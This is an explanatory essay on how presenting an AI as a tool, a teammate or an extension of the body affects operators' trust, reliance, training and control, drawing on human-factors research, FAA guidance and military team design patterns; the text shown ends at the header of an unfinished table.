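# AI as tool, team member or part of the body: how the framing affects trust and training

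## Three ways to present the same AI, and how trust in it is measured

Human-AI teaming is the study and design of work that people and AI systems do together. Much of the research comes from human factors, the discipline that fits machines and procedures to the people who use them. Researchers studied autopilots, ship navigation and process control long before they studied language models in offices. Designers have to decide how to present the AI to its operator, the person who works with it and acts on, supervises or corrects what it does. This presentation, called the framing, consists of the AI's label, interface and behaviour.

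Three framings of AI recur: a tool that the operator uses, a member of the operator's team, and an extension of the operator's body. Some writers call the last the "cyborg" framing, though others use that word for a close style of working with a language model. Advocates of each framing expect it to change how much people trust the system, and misplaced trust has long led to accidents. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

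### One detector, three presentations

Suppose an AI model scans video from a surveillance drone and decides whether each clip shows a threat. It is right on 90 of 100 test clips.

When the AI is presented as a tool, it is labeled "threat detector". The operator pauses the video, draws a box around a rooftop and presses a key. The screen shows "threat" or "no threat", and the AI does nothing more until the next query.

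When the same model is presented as a team member, it has a crew position and speaks over the intercom. It reports a parked truck without being prompted, adds that the light is poor, and asks the operator to look again. When the operator is busy, it offers to watch another sector.

When the AI is presented as an extension of the body, it has no name or voice. A headset shades the suspicious part of the scene in the operator's field of view, or a belt of small motors presses against the skin on the side where the threat is. With practice, the operator may look in the right direction without consciously interpreting the signal.

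The three versions differ in label, interface and behaviour, but they all use the same model, which gets ten clips in a hundred wrong. Any difference in results has to come from what the operator does with the model's right and wrong answers.

Designers do not fully control how people receive a framing. In *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, McCarthy (2024) reviews the dispute between supporters of the tool and teammate metaphors, and describes a third group that drops both labels and measures how well person and machine perform together. He advises practitioners to assume that users will see a teammate whichever metaphor the designer picks. How the AI is described to the operator (role presentation) can therefore differ from how the operator sees it (role perception).

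A new framing often also changes how work is divided. Designers can describe that division with a team design pattern, a reusable description of how people and machines divide tasks and hand them over. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) presents each pattern as a solution to a recurring problem in such teams, with a small diagram showing who performs which task and in what order. Suppose a drone is searching an area where civilians may appear. In one pattern, the drone flies low by itself while a human watches. If civilians come into view, the human takes over, weighs their privacy against a thorough search, and sets the altitude. In another pattern, the human decides before take-off to forbid low flight over civilians, and the drone follows that rule. Deciding early leaves more time for thought, but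 the human knows less about the situation.

Patterns are abstract, and van Diggelen and colleagues warn that they do not guarantee control. Someone still has to make sure that a handover surprises no one. A pattern also does not determine how the AI is framed. The pattern in which the human takes over would work with a warning light, a voice on the intercom or a vest that vibrates at the shoulder.

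### Licklider and Engelbart

All three framings are older than the personal computer. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the idea of AI as a colleague to J. C. R. Licklider and the idea of AI as a tool to Douglas Engelbart, but Licklider's and Engelbart's own texts only partly fit this account.

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted computers that could help people while they were still working out what the problem was, whereas the machines of his day needed a complete program in advance. In 1957 he had recorded his own working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. A fast machine could do most of that. He compared using such a computer to thinking with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own", an idea that supporters of the teammate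 framing have taken up.

The same paper contains the other two framings. Licklider distinguished symbiosis from what he called, borrowing a phrase from a writer named North, "mechanically extended man": older systems in which the operator supplied all the initiative and the machinery extended first the arm and then the eye. But he expected human and machine contributions to blend so completely in many operations that an analyst could hardly separate them, which comes close to the idea of AI as part of oneself. The partnership was also less equal than Tong's word "co-equal" suggests, because people would set the goals and judge the results. Licklider gave the computer "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching, which is the work a threat detector does.

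Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) aimed to raise a person's capability to deal with complex problems. It classed the computer among a person's "artifacts", which supports the tool framing. But Engelbart proposed to improve a whole system, "a trained human being together with his artifacts, language, and methodology", and because that system includes the person, the extension framing fits about as well. His opening illustration, in which an architect works at a large display run by a computer nicknamed the "clerk", also hints at the team-member framing. Engelbart counted training as one of four means of augmentation, alongside the artifacts themselves, so on his account nobody could judge a machine without considering how its user was trained.

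### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another human, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Uncertainty and vulnerability both matter, because an operator who could check every flag instantly and effortlessly would have little need to trust the detector.

Reliance is what the operator does: following the AI's answer, using the system, or delegating a task to it. Lee and See connect trust to reliance using Ajzen and Fishbein's psychological model, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is an attitude, so other factors can affect whether it leads to reliance. An operator may trust the detector but not use it because there is no time to query it or looking at the video takes less effort.

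*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, notes that people sometimes rely on an AI they do not trust, for example out of obedience to authority. It also cites an experiment in which assertive wording raised reliance without changing trust, although another experiment found no direct effect of assertiveness on reliance. These results are relevant to framing because a voice on an intercom must have some tone, while a box on a screen does not need one.

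Some researchers instead use Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition, also very widely cited, which describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. This makes trust an intention, which is one step closer to behaviour than the attitude Lee and See describe. Two experiments that both report a change in "trust" may therefore have measured different things.

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the AI can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the AI's capability. Lee and See call trust that falls short of it "distrust", while Hobbs and Li call it "undertrust" in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). "Undertrust" is the safer word because the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites evidence that distrust is a separate attitude with its own scale.

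Hobbs and Li describe a case where undertrust could cost lives. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 takes control when a crash is imminent, rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. Hobbs and Li credit the system, which uses no machine learning, with saving 13 pilots. Its designers made it wait until after a human pilot would have acted, so that it would rarely interfere. Even so, one pilot in a study of such a system expected pilots to turn it off after a single mistake.

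Trust can be well calibrated on average but wrong in particular cases. Lee and See call how finely trust follows differences in capability "resolution". Suppose the detector is nearly perfect on trucks at noon and poor on people at dusk. An operator who has the same fairly high trust in it in both conditions is about right on average, but trusts it too little at noon and too much at dusk.

### Trust in skill, trust in character

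People can also trust an agent for different qualities. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, takes up Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's distinction between performance trust, which concerns whether the agent is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. Malle and Ullman drew this distinction from studies of how ordinary people use trust-related words.

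Wood illustrates the difference with an AI that selects targets. It may very reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them without accounting for nearby civilians. Such a system earns performance trust but no moral trust. A system with safeguards that prevent some strikes would look less reliable if judged only by its number of strikes, but it might deserve more moral trust because of those safeguards. Trust also depends on the mission, since peacekeepers may see a lethal drone as untrustworthy when a regular army unit values it highly.

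Wood notes that people mostly ask how well a machine performs. Presenting an AI as a team member plausibly leads them to ask other questions too, since many operators might wonder whether a crew member is sincere but few would wonder this about a detector. An experiment that measures only perceived reliability could miss this effect.

Trust can also be classified by its source. Cognitive trust is based on reasons, such as a record of correct flags or an explanation of how the system works, while affective trust is based on feelings, such as ease when using the system or a vague dislike of it. Lee and See describe analytic and affective processes, and add an analogical one, in which people judge an agent by the category it seems to belong to. A label like "teammate" supplies such a category. The National Academies committee listed trust's mix of analysis and feeling among the consistent findings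 of research since 2004. It also noted that reputation and gossip affect how much people trust a system. A pleasant voice could considerably raise affective trust in the drone detector even if the detector still made the same ten errors.

### Counting errors followed and right answers rejected

Researchers cannot observe an attitude, so many look for misplaced trust in decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that did this. They define over-reliance as accepting the AI's incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting its correct advice. Each becomes a rate:

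- Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the operator follows.
- Underreliance is the share of the AI's right answers that the operator rejects.

In this example, two operators work through the 100 drone clips. The answers are yes or no, so an operator who rejects a wrong answer always gets the right one.

| | Operator A | Operator B | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, of 90 | 85 | 75 | 90 |
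| Wrong answers followed, of 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Overreliance | 80% | 20% | – |
| Underreliance | 5.6% | 16.7% | – |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 87 | 83 | 90 |

Both operators do worse than the AI alone. Operator A catches two errors but rejects five right answers, while Operator B catches eight errors but rejects fifteen right answers. B scores lower than A, even though B is far better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

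The reason lies in the proportions. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *u* the underreliance and *o* the overreliance. The share of correct decisions is then

*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

When *a* is 0.9, one percentage point of underreliance lowers accuracy as much as nine percentage points of overreliance, because there are nine times as many right answers to reject as wrong ones to accept. The operator is more accurate than the AI only when they catch more errors than they reject right answers. The two operators are equally accurate when the AI's accuracy is about 84%, and below that their ranking reverses. If the AI were right on only 60 clips and both operators kept the same rates of underreliance and overreliance, A would get about 65 correct and B 82.

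The count also weights all mistakes equally. If the AI's ten errors were missed ambushes, and wrongly rejecting a "no threat" answer led only to a second look, a commander would sensibly prefer B.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each verdict. The first group was right in 61.8% of its decisions and the second in 66.9%, the lowest and highest scores of four groups, so both would have done better by always following the AI.

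The fuller display raised the share of the AI's right answers that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%. It also raised the share of wrong answers they followed, from 56.2% to 64.6%, though the differences on wrong answers across the four groups were not statistically significant. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the groups differed in how often they agreed with the AI but showed no sign of differing in how well they spotted its errors, so accuracy alone would have made the fuller display look better than it was.

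Researchers also disagree about which cases to count. If an operator would have missed a threat unaided and the AI missed it too, the simple count includes the case as overreliance, even though the AI changed nothing. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) avoids this by counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. This requires collecting a first answer, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. A first answer is easy to collect with a detector that responds only when queried. When the signal appears in the operator's own field of view, the operator may never judge the scene without it, which makes the extension framing harder to compare with the others.

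### What a trust questionnaire leaves out

In most experiments on framing, operators also fill in a questionnaire about how dependable the AI seems. Their ratings describe their attitude to the system as a whole. Overreliance and underreliance are separate rates, and calculating either requires knowing which of the AI's answers were right. Two operators could give identical ratings but differ in both rates.

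Even a perfectly calibrated rating would not help. An operator might say she trusts the detector 90%, which is exactly its accuracy, and then follow 90 of its 100 answers at random. On average, she would follow 81 right answers and nine wrong ones. Her overreliance would be 90% and her underreliance 10%, and she would get 82 decisions correct, fewer than A or B. She lacks resolution, which the form does not measure.

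People's attitudes toward a system can also change without much change in their behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that Bauhs and Cooke presented in 1994. Information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

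Some behavioural measures have a similar gap. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the "weight of advice", which is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. Both measure how much the AI changed people's answers, but not whether people were right to change them.

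Questionnaires are still useful because counts of decisions cannot show whether an operator followed the AI because she was confident in it, liked it or was short of time. Researchers studying framing need both ratings and counts to tell whether it changed attitudes, decisions or both. The National Academies committee cites work showing that better calibration does not improve decisions when the person and the machine tend to do well and badly on the same cases. For example, knowing that the detector is weak at dusk is little help to an operator who cannot see at dusk either.

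## The case for presenting AI as a tool

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued for the tool framing for almost thirty years. In early 1997 he held several public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that would take the initiative based on the user's interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and control. In *Human Centered AI*, an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman (2021) grants that both views have value but calls it dangerous to start a design from machine autonomy. The goal, he writes, is "to amplify, rather than erode, human agency". Language models have not changed his mind, and in the newsletter *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2026) maintains that only people have intentions and that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)".

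McCarthy notes that, by Shneiderman's own account, most researchers in the field disagree with him. But others support his view. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?*, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, objects to the word "partner" because it anthropomorphizes AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has adopted the tool framing as a safety principle. Human-factors researchers still disagree about the question, and *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) is a set of essays on it.

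### Who answers for the result

The argument for presenting AI as a tool is that an AI model, however capable, has no more aims or obligations than a hammer does. McCarthy quotes a researcher named Sarkar, who points out that nobody speaks of "carpenter-hammer collaboration".

Groom and Nass reached a related conclusion in 2007 by considering what people need from a teammate, such as a willingness to put the group's needs first. They argued that robots would fail as teammates because they lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that people would come to distrust and reject them. This argument depends on what robots can do, and McCarthy cites many researchers who expect machines to acquire the missing abilities. An argument from responsibility is stronger, because even an AI that understood its colleagues perfectly would not be answerable for a crash.

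If the machine has no duties, some person must have them. Shneiderman assigns them to the user, who should get "predictable and controllable devices for which they can take responsibility". The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* mostly assigns them to the system's designer, who takes over responsibility from the operator whenever automation takes over a task that people used to do. So the tool framing rules out blaming the AI, but it does not settle which human to blame. If the drone detector misses an ambush, Shneiderman's principle suggests blaming the operator, while the FAA's suggests blaming the manufacturer.

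The FAA calls its principle "Avoid Personification". Its roadmap's summary reads "Treat AI as a tool, not a human", and the full text replaces "tool" with "an algorithm or computer". Under this principle, an AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. It can affect the crew's tasks, but it cannot take part in crew resource management, which is how a flight crew coordinates its work. The FAA also avoids writing about "trust in AI".

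The FAA's second reason, after responsibility, is that personifying an automated system gives the false impression that it will malfunction as a human would. Pilots need to know the system's actual modes and malfunctions. A human lookout who can spot a truck at dusk can probably spot a person too, but the drone detector may spot only one of them. Etzioni describes the same unevenness in language models, which can answer a question brilliantly and then fail badly when someone rewords it slightly. The FAA bases its principle on aviation's long experience with complex automation and does not cite an experiment in which pilots flew with both a personified system and a plain one.

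Finally, the tool framing directs attention to results. Etzioni says that people have to consider a human colleague's feelings, but that with an AI only the answers matter. An operator who thinks this way should ask whether the system improves the result, and often it does not. Communications of the ACM reports a finding from the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence that people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

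### The human directs and the system executes

Shneiderman and Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher who herself favours the teammate view, summarise the operator's role as "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution" (quoted in McCarthy). The drone detector's operator would see which part of the video the system is about to analyse, start the analysis, and be able to stop it or change its settings.

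Shneiderman treats human control and computer automation as separate scales, so a design that gives people a lot of control can also be highly automated. In slides for a talk, Shneiderman (2021) compares four ways of giving a patient pain relief. A morphine drip bag is low on both scales. An automatic dispenser is high on automation only, and a dispenser that the patient operates is high on human control only. He prefers a system that the patient guides and a clinician monitors, which is high on both. He also marks danger zones at the extremes, because people as well as machines can have too much control.

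Shneiderman's terms reflect this view. He uses "supertools" for features such as camera controls and text autocompletion. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, he prefers "tele-bots" to "teammates" for devices that people control from a distance, such as surgical robots and Mars rovers. For systems that people control less directly, he proposes control centres. According to The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI*, these should show what is happening and what will happen next, give feedback on every action, and keep an audit trail for later investigation.

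He has applied the same thinking to chatbots. He writes in his newsletter that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles, but that most users do not know about them. He proposes putting a panel of buttons, menus and sliders beside the text box, so that users can recognize the options instead of recalling them. The panel would also remove the suggestion of a humanlike agent.

However, Hobbs and Li warn that showing operators more of an AI system's state, such as what it perceives, can distract them or lead them to overtrust the system. The car-pricing experiment by Mishra and colleagues is consistent with this warning.

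### Five patterns of control

How much an operator has to keep in mind depends on how directly they control the machine. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) describe five patterns of "meaningful human control", the idea that people should remain in control of decisions about the use of force. They argue that control is meaningful only if the operator has the mental resources to exercise it and the machine behaves predictably enough where it operates.

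The simplest pattern is real-time control, in which the machine carries out each instruction immediately, as when a soldier flies a small reconnaissance drone. The soldier needs situation awareness, an accurate picture of what the machine is doing and what surrounds it. Van Diggelen and colleagues include ethical concerns in this picture, so the soldier should also notice when the drone is filming somebody's home.

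When a situation is too complex for one person to follow, several people can follow it together. A pilot and a sensor operator control the Reaper, a large armed drone, from a ground station, often with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. Under this distributed real-time control, the group must understand the whole situation even though each member may understand only part of it, so talking to each other is part of controlling the drone.

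Sometimes people can't steer a machine in real time because the radio link is poor, a signal might give away the machine's position, events move too fast, or there are too many machines. Under prior control, people give precise instructions and the machine carries them out hours or days later. This requires anticipatory awareness, the ability to imagine in advance every situation that could raise a moral question. Suppose a planner sends a drone low over a village on a route that avoids its sacred buildings. If the drone then meets a funeral procession the planner didn't anticipate, the planner may have lost control.

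The Harpy, a weapon that circles in search of enemy radar, shows how design can make anticipation easier. Operators specify the radar's signature, and the weapon then searches for up to two hours and attacks without further instruction. The designers limited its flying time so that operators have to predict only two hours ahead, and did not intend it for unpredictable places such as cities.

In goal-based control, the operator gives the machine an outcome to achieve and the machine chooses the actions. The operator still has to anticipate the situation, and also needs system understanding, which means knowing how the machine will turn the goal into actions. This knowledge need not be technical. For example, a driver who enters a destination into a navigation system can predict the result well enough by knowing that roads lead there and that the system follows basic traffic rules.

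The film *Slaughterbots* (2017) shows a much harder case, in which swarms of tiny drones use uploaded photographs of people's faces to hunt them. An operator would have to know what the drones do when the target is standing among bystanders, looks like somebody else or has a partly hidden face. Van Diggelen and colleagues think it unlikely that any operator could know all this, and call such a weapon insufficiently controllable and unethical.

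In their fifth pattern, human-machine teaming, people and machines coordinate when they need to and otherwise work without contact. Two soldiers might wait at the rear while two dog-shaped robots search a building and report a hidden compartment or a man in a closet. The soldiers need justified trust that the robots will pursue the right goals and coordinate when necessary, which takes time to build. They cannot hand the whole job to the robots, though each soldier can handle several at once. Van Diggelen and colleagues judged that AI was not yet good enough for this pattern, but it has advanced considerably since they wrote.

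The machine stops resembling a tool somewhere within goal-based control. Van Diggelen and colleagues place actions and goals on a continuum, so there is no sharp line. A practical test is whether the operator can predict the machine's actions from the instruction. The driver with the navigation system can do this, but a commander who tells a swarm to win the battle cannot. In teaming, the machines no longer resemble tools, because the robots take part in deciding when to involve the soldiers.

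Responsibility also becomes harder to assign as control becomes less direct, partly because more people and machines share it and partly because people can evade blame more easily. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore recommend using the more complex patterns only when there is a compelling reason. They do not rank any pattern as best in itself, but their advice makes direct control the default, much as Shneiderman would want.

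### What operators have to learn

If the AI is a tool, training for it resembles training on any other complicated device. The FAA takes this view and wants designers to treat most problems between pilots and AI as ordinary automation problems, for which aviation already has design principles and training methods.

Operators first need to learn what the system can and cannot do. With the drone detector, they need to know which objects it can recognize, what a "no threat" result covers, and how its accuracy changes with light, height and weather.

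Operators also have to know when the tool fails and what a failure looks like. A frozen picture is obvious, but a detector that has never seen a certain type of vehicle may return "no threat" as quickly as usual. This part of the training is the hardest to write because, as the FAA concedes, engineers may be unable to identify all the abnormal behaviour of a system that learned its task from data. Any list of failures that operators memorize will therefore have gaps.

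The list can also go out of date. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed while in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A pilot can study a learned system's faults once and rely on that knowledge until the next update, but a learning system's faults may change between flights.

Finally, operators must be able to do the job without the AI. *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* (Taylor, 2022), a review of Shneiderman's book, counts the ability to perform essential tasks by hand among the lessons of highly automated systems. A drone crew could practise by scanning some of its video with the detector switched off. This would keep their skills up for when the system fails and give them their own judgments to compare with the detector's results. Training experiments would need to test whether such exercises correct misplaced trust.

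### Complacency and disuse

Complacency and automation bias are typical failures in using tools. A complacent operator stops checking a system because it has worked so well. Automation bias, which often accompanies complacency, is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for information oneself. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) calls automation bias the biggest risk of working with AI, and says that people favour a system's suggestions even over correct information that contradicts them. Etzioni gives the example of AI that has swayed sentencing decisions too much.

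Part of the problem is that watching a reliable machine is dull. In classic vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people struggled to keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Fluent language may add to the problem. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on decision support, describes a "fluency trap" that raises trust without improving decisions.

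The other failure is disuse. Hobbs and Li report that people generally start by assuming automation is perfect, lose trust quickly once it makes a mistake, and may switch it off if it gives too many false alarms. Etzioni has seen doctors give too little weight to an AI's decisions.

A single detector can produce both failures in the same operator. Suppose the drone detector gets 90% of threats and 90% of harmless clips right, and that in the field only one clip in a hundred shows a threat. A thousand clips would then give these results:

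| | Real threats | Harmless clips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector answers "threat" | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Detector answers "no threat" | 1 | 891 | 892 |

Eleven out of twelve alarms are false, so the operator will be tempted to ignore them or turn the detector off. But an alarm raises the chance of a threat from one in a hundred to one in twelve, which is worth a second look if the threat might be an ambush. Only one in 892 "no threat" answers is wrong, so the operator will probably stop checking them long before one is wrong.

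Advocates of the tool framing would let the operator adjust the detector to accept more missed threats on one mission and more false alarms on another. Hobbs and Li recommend adjustable settings because missions differ in what counts as a nuisance. Such settings help with disuse but do little about complacency.

People can become complacent even about systems that seem like plain tools, which is a problem for the argument that calling AI a tool keeps expectations modest. The crew of the Royal Majesty followed a navigation system with no name or personality off course until the ship ran aground. If people assume from the start that automation is perfect, calling it a tool will not lower their expectations. The framing may remove one source of overtrust, the belief that the machine understands as a colleague would, but operators can still overtrust it because it usually works.

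### Systems that act without being asked

Unlike hand tools, many AI systems start work by themselves or choose their own route to a goal. Critics of the tool framing say that nobody can supervise such a system like an instrument, because the operator would need to know what it is about to do and have time to stop it. McCarthy reports their complaint that Shneiderman's favourite examples, such as digital cameras and satellite navigation, are too simple to test the idea. Ryen White, who writes about AI agents for search, raised a similar point with Shneiderman after a talk in March 2026, citing AI's growing ability to carry out long and complex tasks.

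Chirag Shah, White's co-author, makes a different objection in the same newsletter. He agrees that an AI is strictly a tool but thinks calling it one understates the stakes, since "a hammer does not reshape what users believe they know". He argues that AI systems do, because companies deploy them as if they had agency. His argument partly supports Shneiderman's control panel, but Shah wants proof that such an interface works. He suggests a competition to build a search interface that is measurably better for learning than an empty prompt box.

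Shneiderman's side can answer that machines acted unprompted long before modern AI. He lists the implanted pacemaker among his "active appliances", and nobody calls a pacemaker a teammate. The F-16's ground-collision system takes control from the pilot automatically, but it makes only one simple manoeuvre, which pilots can learn in advance. Its designers ranked its requirements: "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Nobody has to supervise the system in the last seconds before a potential crash, because the designers decided beforehand what it may do.

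The same approach can keep a machine that learns within safe limits. Hobbs and Li describe run time assurance, in which a simple monitor checks each command from a complex controller and changes any that would break a safety limit. Engineers understand the monitor completely, even if they cannot fully explain the controller. Hobbs and Li consider this method the most likely way to certify advanced control systems in the near term.

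People may still supervise a machine after giving it a goal. Operators at control stations direct ships by setting waypoints and thresholds, which they can change at any moment. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of research on machines as teammates, concedes that a pilot will probably treat even an advanced autopilot as part of the plane's controls, and set a heading much as one chooses a floor in a lift. Samu and colleagues find that many AI systems that help with decisions remain largely passive, which the researchers consider a shortcoming.

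This reply is convincing where someone can state in advance what the machine must never do, in terms that a simple monitor can check, such as height above the ground. An AI agent that drafts a whole legal brief is much harder to contain, because no simple monitor can tell a misleading paragraph from a sound one. The lawyer could preview every step, as Shneiderman's rule requires, but would lose much of the time that delegating the work was supposed to save.

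Supporters of the teammate framing also want people to keep the final say. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) says that an AI teammate should not take over control from a human, and *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* denies that calling an AI a teammate implies humanlike agency. The two sides differ more over what the AI should do between receiving an instruction and delivering the result, when a teammate would be expected to warn, ask questions and adapt without waiting for a command.

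## The case for presenting AI as a team member

Demir, McNeese, Cooke and colleagues ran simulated missions in which a crew of three (a pilot, a navigator and a sensor operator) flew a drone to a series of targets. In some crews, a computer agent took one of the three positions. According to the National Academies committee, the agent could exchange messages in simple English but did not anticipate what its crewmates would need to know, so they had to ask, which delayed their work on the targets. The people also picked up the agent's habits, and coordination eventually broke down across the whole crew.

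*Human–Autonomy Teaming* reports that crews with the agent still performed about as well as crews of human novices, though worse than crews that included an expert. The agent ran on ACT-R, a model of human cognition much older than today's language models, so the results are a poor guide to how well a current system would coordinate. But they illustrate the main argument for the team-member framing, which is that a machine that answers when asked can still delay its crew, because its crewmates do not always know what to ask for.

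### What makes something a team member

Following research on human teams, the National Academies committee defines a team as an interdependent group whose members each have a role and work towards a shared goal. Interdependence separates members from equipment. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but none of them depends on the soldier or shares an understanding of the mission. The definition also excludes some groups of people, such as soldiers who report separately to the same officer and each receive separate orders.

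By this definition, a team member does not have to be human. The committee points to the military's long history of working with dogs and other animals. It also considers humanlike features misleading in an AI, since AI differs from people in so many ways.

O'Neill and colleagues (2022) also require a team member to have a minimum level of autonomy. Autonomy is easier to judge if one asks, as the committee does, whom a system is independent of and what it is free to do. A spacecraft that shuts itself down when it detects a fault has a lot of autonomy to protect itself, but perhaps none to choose its destination. The drone detector that reports only when the operator presses a key would hardly qualify as a team member under O'Neill's rule. The version that offers to watch another sector is a stronger candidate, even if it has no control over weapons.

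Wynne and Lyons (2018) ask what leads a person to see a machine as a teammate. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* lists six facets from their model: agency, benevolence, interdependence, rich communication, synchrony and a focus on the team. The detector would seem to have agency if it chose where to look, and benevolence if it appeared to want the operator to succeed. It would be in synchrony with her if its reports came when she could use them.

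These facets describe how people perceive a machine's role, so a machine can rate highly on some of them without doing a team member's work. Paro, a robotic baby seal that keeps people company, seems quite humanlike to them, but it has no autonomy and nobody depends on it to finish a task. A warehouse cart that plans its own routes is highly autonomous but has no social relationship with anyone. The same review describes a survey of workers about technologies they considered intelligent, in which about a third regarded theirs as a teammate.

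Researchers are not much more consistent than the workers were. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 252 papers on human-AI teams and set aside 111 because they used "teaming" to mean only that a system included people and AI. The 53 experimental papers it analysed covered five types of team. In one experiment, a person and a face-recognition system decided whom to let into a building. In another, two people and an AI flew a reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over easily from one type to another, which is a good reason to be careful with general claims about "AI teammates".

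### Why mutual dependence changes the design

People can depend on each other in different ways, and the case for a team-member framing is much stronger for some of them. Hughes and Habli use a scheme from psychology with four types of interdependence, which a drone crew can illustrate:

- Pooled: the operator and the AI each search half of the area and add up what they find.
- Sequential: the AI flags a clip and then the operator judges it.
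- Reciprocal: the operator and the AI go back and forth, and each answer changes what the other does next.
- Intensive: the whole crew, including the AI, works on the problem together.

A good tool can handle the first two. In the last two, either side may have to act first, and each needs to know what the other is about to do. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* compares an autopilot with an autonomous drone that flies beside a pilot as a wingman. The pilot's life depends on both, but the autopilot does a rigid job that the pilot can easily check. The drone may have to decide by itself when to help, and the pilot has to hand over control without knowing exactly what it will do.

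Such a partnership needs more than correct outputs. The pilot and the wingman must be able to predict each other. Each has to pass on information before the other needs it, which the agent in the simulated drone crew failed to do. Human teams generally perform better when members volunteer information than when they wait to be asked. Each also has to notice when the other is in difficulty and step in. The National Academies committee counts this mutual back-up among the main benefits of thinking in terms of teams.

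A designer who thinks of the AI as a tool may leave all of this out. A tool's specification covers what the tool does, how the operator controls it and how it displays its state, but rarely what information it should have about the operator, such as whether she is busy or has already seen the truck. Training has the same gap, because a course on a device's functions and faults does not teach operators to keep the device's information up to date.

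Shneiderman's side can rightly reply that engineers can build timely alerts into a supertool. The committee's argument is strongest as advice about what to build. The committee conceded in 2022 that AI systems fell well short of what an effective teammate needs, and it defended the metaphor mainly because it gives designers criteria to aim for and three decades of teamwork research to draw on. It also argued that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable, and they have become far more capable since. But this doesn't mean that operators should be told the system is a "teammate". Designers could use the criteria and still present the system to the crew under a plain technical name.

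### An AI that announces, asks and hands over

An AI built to these criteria would announce its intentions. In an example from *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a robot tells its partner that it plans to complete the tasks in area 3 because those tasks matter to the partner. Knowing the robot's intention lets the partner plan around it, and a lack of such notice can delay physical handovers between people and robots. The stated reason is meant to build trust in the robot's motives.

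In one experiment cited in the review, participants followed a path planner's suggestions to re-route a drone twice as often when they could see the reasons for them. Their compliance was also no longer related to how much they trusted the planner. More compliance is only an improvement if the planner's advice is good, and the review does not report whether people became better at rejecting bad routes.

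The AI also has to ask for what it lacks, hand over tasks it cannot finish, and let the operator redirect it while it works. NASA's principles for human-autonomy teams, which the National Academies committee summarises, require two-way communication about goals and reasons. They also require the machine to show what it is doing and why, and the operator to direct how the work is divided as conditions change.

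Teams can work better when they talk less. In experiments on crews under time pressure, the best teams shared their broad intentions and left out most of the detail. The National Academies committee doubts that ordinary language suits every team, since pilots and soldiers already use signals and short codes to avoid its ambiguities. The detector on the intercom might work best with a vocabulary of twenty fixed phrases.

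### Working out who needs help with what

Designers can decide which of these exchanges a system needs by using interdependence analysis, part of the coactive design method that Johnson and colleagues published in 2014. The analyst splits a job into steps and considers more than one way to staff each one. For every candidate, the analyst asks whether it could do the step alone, do it with less than full reliability, do it only with help, or not do it at all. The analyst then asks whether another member's help would be necessary, make the result more reliable or only save time.

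Suppose a drone crew has to check a street at dusk, when its detector often misses people, before a patrol drives down it. The analysis might look like this:

| Step | If the AI does it | If the operator does it | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
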